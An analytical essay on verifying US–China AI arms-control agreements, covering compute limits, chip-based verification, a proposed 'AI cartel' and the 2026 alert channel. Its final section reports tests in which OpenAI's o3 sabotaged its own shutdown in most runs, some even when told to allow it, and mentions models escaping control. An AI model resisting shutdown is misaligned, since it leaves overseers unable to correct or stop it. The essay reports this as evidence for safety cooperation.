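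### Why AI, and why not an inspectorate?

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components and enabling technologies, such as microprocessors, because they thought states gain little from jointly limiting them. Their judgement about AI is therefore an extrapolation, and some people think limiting AI would bring enormous gains.

In their article's conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe confidently predict that the signs of military use will be buried in an AI system's code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. States would refuse because the same algorithms will be used in many weapons and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about what states do with AI, but accept that a government could then respond only after the harm was done.

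Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI could push other weapons into the dead zone. A warship is recognisable partly because it has a crew to house and protect. A self-steering cargo ship could carry missiles and look much like any other. Civilian software may also be quick to convert to military use, since developers can retrain a model for a new task in hours, while rebuilding a factory would take months.

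Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Nuclear inspectors can stay inside a small, separate industry, but inspectors of a leading AI model might need its algorithms, training data and details of how its owner uses it. That access could expose military systems and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe prefer an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable.

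They also say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. This is the weakest part of their argument. Their evidence is that the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models despite American restrictions on chip exports, but this does not show that the company could do without advanced chips. Very few manufacturers make those chips, and most proposals for verifying AI agreements start from that fact.

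### Monitoring computing power

Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that need a lot of electricity and cooling. An agreement could limit large training runs or require notice of them without anyone having to decide whether a model is military. Daley considers a modest version in which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set size. He thinks large runs are visible enough to make this defensible for now.

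Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a far stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A small hidden cluster would be of limited use because 16 H100s running constantly at full speed would take about two years to reach the banned level.

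Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. R1, which Vaynman and Volpe use as evidence against choke points, would therefore have been over the limit.

The disclosure problem is much harder to avoid. Under the draft treaty, a developer would have to submit all its training code and data for review before each monitored run, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. Although the inspectors could not take data away, they could remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaks because they think an unrestricted race could end in human extinction.

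Coe and Vaynman's model helps explain the disagreement. In the model, A(τ) is the value to a state of racing or attacking using what its inspectors have learned. If leaders believed that a race would probably end in catastrophe, racing would be worth less to them, and the monitored state could safely allow more inspection. Vaynman and Volpe hold such beliefs constant to isolate the effect of technology. Scher and colleagues expect those beliefs to change, but concede that neither government is worried enough today.

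Even someone checking only the size of a run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. He also expects the difficulties to make each other worse. A state that fears spying shares less, the missing data leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement then demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, and there was no technical way to determine how many were enough.

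The amount of computation used in training is also a poor long-term measure of what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, a level that nobody would be monitoring. They therefore want to ban some AI research as well, and inspectors would have to police that ban largely through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Models can also improve by doing more computation when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare.

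### Can chips prove what they did?

Chips that could prove what they had been doing without revealing the work would ease the trade-off. For example, a chip might keep a cryptographically signed record of its activity, which the other side could compare with what the owner had declared. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what such a system collects, keeps and passes on, which he calls "filterability". He regards it as unproven against a determined government.

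In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways of checking compliance that could back each other up: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect the chip-based and sensor-based methods to remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress. They say methods that rely on people could be ready sooner.

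Researchers have since worked on several of the missing pieces. AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so a cheater can blame the chips for any mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a way to remove that excuse, so that a claimed computation either passes or fails. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to collect evidence from a cluster's data traffic when the two sides have no processor they both trust. Neither method would find an undeclared data centre.

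Power meters reveal less about the work being done, but they also provide weaker evidence of compliance. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), some computation could stay hidden from power readings, though a verifier can reduce the amount by rerunning some of the declared work on its own hardware. Full cryptographic proofs would be more convincing, but Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that such proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query even for models far smaller than today's largest. Their faster method checks random samples, but they designed it for cloud customers, and treaty verifiers would face tougher opponents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

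### All of AI, or only its military uses?

The dead-zone argument is strongest against an agreement that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. A limit on all large training runs would not require inspectors to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman noticed that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles in the interwar years. Nobody would have had to tell an army lorry from a civilian one, but the powers would have had to give up civilian lorries too. Coe and Vaynman left such deals to further research.

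The economic cost of limiting AI depends on where the threshold is set. Requiring declarations of the largest runs would cost the civilian economy little, but the ban that Scher and colleagues propose would cost far more. They would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, but each exception adds a distinction that inspectors must check.

In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, large-scale training looks more like aircraft and ships than like cyber weapons, because it is fairly easy to recognise but connected to many other activities. For such technologies, states have often agreed to limits they could check through intelligence or restricted inspections. Vaynman and Volpe do not draw this conclusion themselves, and it will hold only as long as advanced AI needs conspicuous amounts of computing power.

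Most military uses of AI remain in the dead zone. The software that lets a drone choose its own target may not need a large training run, and an army can install it without changing how the aircraft looks. Limits on computing power might slow the development of the most capable models, but they would reveal little about which weapons already use AI.

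## What could the United States and China agree on, and when?

Members of the AI cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose would go on competing, without limits on AI itself, but they would follow shared standards that keep military AI recognisable. Those standards would allow governments to negotiate limits later if a weapon became too destabilising or too expensive.

### The AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe set out the idea of an AI cartel in September 2025, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The cartel would bring together the leading AI states and the multinational companies that build the technology. Members would follow one set of rules and impose stricter ones on outsiders. A government that wanted military AI or a security guarantee from a member would first have to adopt the cartel's standards. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporters of civilian nuclear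 technology coordinate their rules. India could not buy sensitive technology from members until the group granted it an exemption in 2008.

The standards would create differences between military and civilian AI that the technology itself lacks. Developers might have to embed a cryptographic watermark in every military system, run military systems on dedicated chips, or build them on networks with no link to civilian ones. They might also have to design military systems to produce explanations of their decisions that a person can follow. Auditors would check that these features were present and working. Vaynman and Volpe offer this as a first sketch and leave the details to a later study.

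The obvious way for an army to pass a weapon off as civilian is to leave the watermark out. Vaynman and Volpe rely on audits to catch this, but the auditors would need access to military systems and development sites, and fear of that kind of access is why Vaynman and Volpe reject an "IAEA for AI". Auditors who looked only at chips and network connections would learn fewer secrets, but nothing about the software. Vaynman and Volpe add that early standards make later deception harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. Iran still kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until outsiders exposed it in 2002.

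Some markers might last because armies want them for other reasons. Silos distinguish missiles from space rockets, but planners built them to protect the missiles. Armed forces have a similar reason to isolate their AI from civilian networks, since isolation keeps intruders out, but they have no such reason to add a watermark.

Companies would have to take part, because they lead AI development. Vaynman and Volpe point out that companies have joined restrictive schemes for their own benefit, whether to charge higher prices, avoid exclusion from a market, or get government help. Certified timber, for example, sells for more. The US chemical industry stood to lose up to $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the Kimberley Process, a scheme against trade in conflict diamonds, governments supply customs checks that no company could organise.

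Timber, chemicals and diamonds are traded across borders, so a seller who ignores the rules loses foreign customers. An American company that supplies the Pentagon wouldn't face that pressure, because it wouldn't sell the same system to the Chinese army anyway. The Pentagon and the Chinese military could each require a watermark in their contracts, but only if they already wanted one.

Vaynman and Volpe reject American dominance as an alternative because of their doubtful claim that AI has no choke points. They also reject a deal between two powers alone, like the US–Soviet cooperation behind the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, because the European Union and others have significant AI capabilities and private companies may shape how AI spreads as much as states do. Still, a cartel missing either the United States or China would achieve little, so even with a wider membership, those two would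 have to agree, which is difficult.

### Do the conditions for a cartel hold?

Vaynman and Volpe expect members to be tempted to cheat, and they list when the temptation would be small enough. A state that secretly gets ahead must be unable to keep its lead for long or gain much from it. In particular, the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work, must not be able to eliminate its adversaries. Disguising weapons that used to be recognisable must bring no large or lasting advantage. The rules must also not expose company secrets if doing so would weaken a member's wider position.

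They also assume that the United States and China are roughly level and that breakthroughs soon become public. They concede that if any of these conditions changed significantly, the temptation to cheat could rule out cooperation.

In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in one strike, because nobody could test such an attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or unpredictable deployments. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack out of fear of a breakthrough that was never possible.

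Rough parity is more doubtful. Vaynman and Volpe's main evidence for it is the success of DeepSeek. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reply that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones, and that China trails in both leading models and the hardware to run them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China's chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending export controls, and a country can lag badly in chips while staying closer in models. But American policy is to prevent the parity that the cartel would need, and that same week the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing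 power.

Vaynman and Volpe assumed that AI breakthroughs would become public, and the record is mixed. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. The breakthrough did become public, but Anthropic chose when, and it gave selected defenders access first. Dodge and Hochberg think the company only delayed the spread of this ability. If so, Vaynman and Volpe were right that leads are short, but for a while one company still had the means to break into many of the world's computers.

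Unreleased models could also undermine parity. Chinese developers may keep up partly by learning from the outputs of American models, which they cannot do with a model that only its maker can use. If so, the gap could widen without anyone in Beijing knowing by how much. Nobody can know whether the cartel's rules would expose company secrets until those rules are written.

### What a change of leader could achieve

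In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe write that the barriers AI poses to cooperation hold "regardless of political conditions". If they are right, a new leader in Beijing or Washington could make the other side question its beliefs without bringing a treaty any closer.

The earlier worked example can show why, though adapting it to AI is this reference's inference, not Vaynman's. As before, p is the chance that the rival cheats. Suppose light monitoring detects nothing because military AI looks like civilian AI. The monitoring itself still causes a loss of 0.4, but the loss from cheating stays at 6. Intrusive monitoring still reduces the loss from cheating to 1, but the monitoring itself now causes a loss of 2 instead of 1 because inspectors see so much else. If markers made military AI recognisable, light monitoring would work as it did in the earlier example.

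| Choice | No markers, p = 0.25 | No markers, p = 0.5 | Markers, p = 0.25 | Markers, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Informal understanding | **1.5** | −1.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Light agreement | 1.1 | −1.4 | **1.98** | **0.35** |
| Intrusive agreement | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

Without markers, a monitored agreement is not the best choice at any value of p. At even odds, every kind of deal is worse than no deal. An unknown new leader cannot bring a distrustful government's estimate below 0.5, so risking fails however great the upheaval. Hedging also fails, because a government that has begun to doubt a partner is still better off with an informal understanding than with uninformative reports.

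With markers, a light agreement becomes worthwhile when p is below about 0.55. A government that started with p at 0.9 would still have to believe there was roughly an 87 per cent chance that the new leadership mattered, so politics would still make an agreement difficult. Vaynman's theory also predicts intrusive monitoring between distrustful rivals rather than a light agreement.

Making inspections less revealing would also help. At even odds, an intrusive agreement is worthwhile if the harm from its monitoring is below 1.5, and chips that can prove what they did without disclosing the work might reduce the harm that much. Either way, a change of leader could help only after the engineers had succeeded.

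### Military limits and safety cooperation

A state might gain by breaking the weapons limits discussed so far. But governments can also cooperate to prevent accidents that neither wants, for instance by warning each other when an AI system gets out of control. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that mutual warnings are worth 2 to each side, and that a government which gives warnings but receives none loses 1 by revealing a weakness. If the other side is equally likely to warn or stay silent, the arrangement is worth 0.5 on average, even without monitoring. It stays worthwhile as long as the chance of silence is below two in three, so an agreement with little monitoring might be enough.

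The US–China talks in the autumn of 2026 were mostly of this kind. In September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the two countries agreed to set up the alert channel and a continuing dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

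The first round of the dialogue took place inside the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vaynman and Volpe note that the Nuclear Suppliers Group also began with commercial concerns about fair competition between exporters and took up the spread of weapons later. They think AI governance could develop the same way. The parallel is loose so far, because chips are the commercial question that most divides the two countries on AI.

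As of mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. That seems right, since an official who has never dealt with the sender may mistake a real warning for a trick.

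Safety cooperation also has a disclosure problem, though a smaller one. A laboratory that reports a model's escape also reveals what the model can do, and a good test of hacking ability is useful to anyone trying to build a model that hacks better. The alert channel would also do little about deliberate attacks, because Beijing is unlikely to use it to report its own spies. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). Ten months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its Claude Code tool to spy on about thirty organisations.

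Trump and Xi came closest to a military limit when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged that AI always remain under human control, but mentions no agreement on military use. Neither account describes a written text or a way to check compliance, so Vaynman would not count what Bessent described as a formal agreement.

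An informal promise fits the table's prediction for cases where monitoring does not work. It may hold anyway, because neither leader has much reason to let a machine start a war. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves a list of targets in a few seconds. And if one side decided full automation was worth the risk, the other might not find out until the fighting began.

### Does current politics count as volatility?

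Trump had been back in office since January 2025 and Xi had led China since 2012, so the autumn 2026 agreements came without the sort of upheaval that Vaynman studies. This suggests that shared worry about AI can produce light cooperation by itself. It doesn't contradict her theory, which is about averages and mainly about arms.

The US midterm elections on 3 November are a borderline case. They chose a new Congress but left the president in place, so they fall outside the dissertation's measure of "top-down" volatility. Vaynman's broader definition could include them if they made Beijing expect a different policy, much as she thinks the 1986 midterms mattered to Moscow. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts after Shenzhen listed shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the détente, alongside chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal.

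Official statements, such as Xi's calls for human control or Trump's changing remarks, are not volatility in Vaynman's sense. In September Trump agreed to the alert channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Such remarks may change what a rival believes, but they come from the same government as before, and a government that planned to cheat could make them too. The calls for stricter regulation that prominent Americans made before the September summit don't qualify either, unless they grow into unrest or give Beijing some other reason to reconsider its view of Washington.

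Clearer cases of leadership change are coming. The Chinese Communist Party is due to hold a congress in 2027, which may show whether Xi intends to stay in power, and the US Constitution requires a new president in January 2029. Mueller expects both countries to change leaders before anyone builds AGI.

Vaynman's theory suggests, though she has not made this prediction, that a new American president would be more likely to lead to hedging than to risking. If the Shenzhen understanding lasted until 2029, each government would have gained some confidence in the other and might want the promise in writing before a successor could drop it. But a written version would add little unless reports or markers could reveal a breach. Vaynman and Volpe think markers will get harder to introduce as armed forces build AI into more of their weapons, so waiting for the politics to change first would be a mistake.

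### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should refuse AI arms control altogether. They argue that China intends to cheat, and that the rule of law would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party made sure Chinese companies ignored it. In their view, China is also behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They regard inspection as hopeless because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. Instead, they want to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent for as long as possible.

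Vaynman and Volpe largely agree with Dodge and Hochberg about inspecting military AI. But denying China chips and verifying an agreement both depend on tracking chips. If Washington can track them well enough to keep them out of China, the two countries could probably count many of them under an agreement. If it can't, some chips will reach China despite the controls. Dodge and Hochberg's own examples include three men charged in Singapore over servers with restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the choke points will lose half their effectiveness in five to ten years. If so, the United States has some reason to bargain while it is still ahead.

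Dodge and Hochberg's historical cases support their argument less than they suppose. As they note, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond, so neither more trust nor better inspections would have helped. The Soviet Union violated arms treaties, but it also destroyed the missiles it had promised to destroy under the INF Treaty, while American inspectors watched. Distrust is a good reason to demand inspections, and it rules out an agreement only where inspections cannot work or would reveal too much. That may be true of military AI, but it does not follow from China's intentions.

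The argument is weakest against safety cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg, in a section they say an AI model largely wrote, describe tests by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow it. A lead over China would not make American models more obedient. A Chinese laboratory could also lose control of a model, and Washington would want to hear about it quickly. An alert channel would not slow American developers, so it would not give China time to catch up. The Trump administration has treated chip controls and safety cooperation as compatible. It tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and AsiaOne reported that Bessent then described the promise on human involvement as one of the trip's main achievements.
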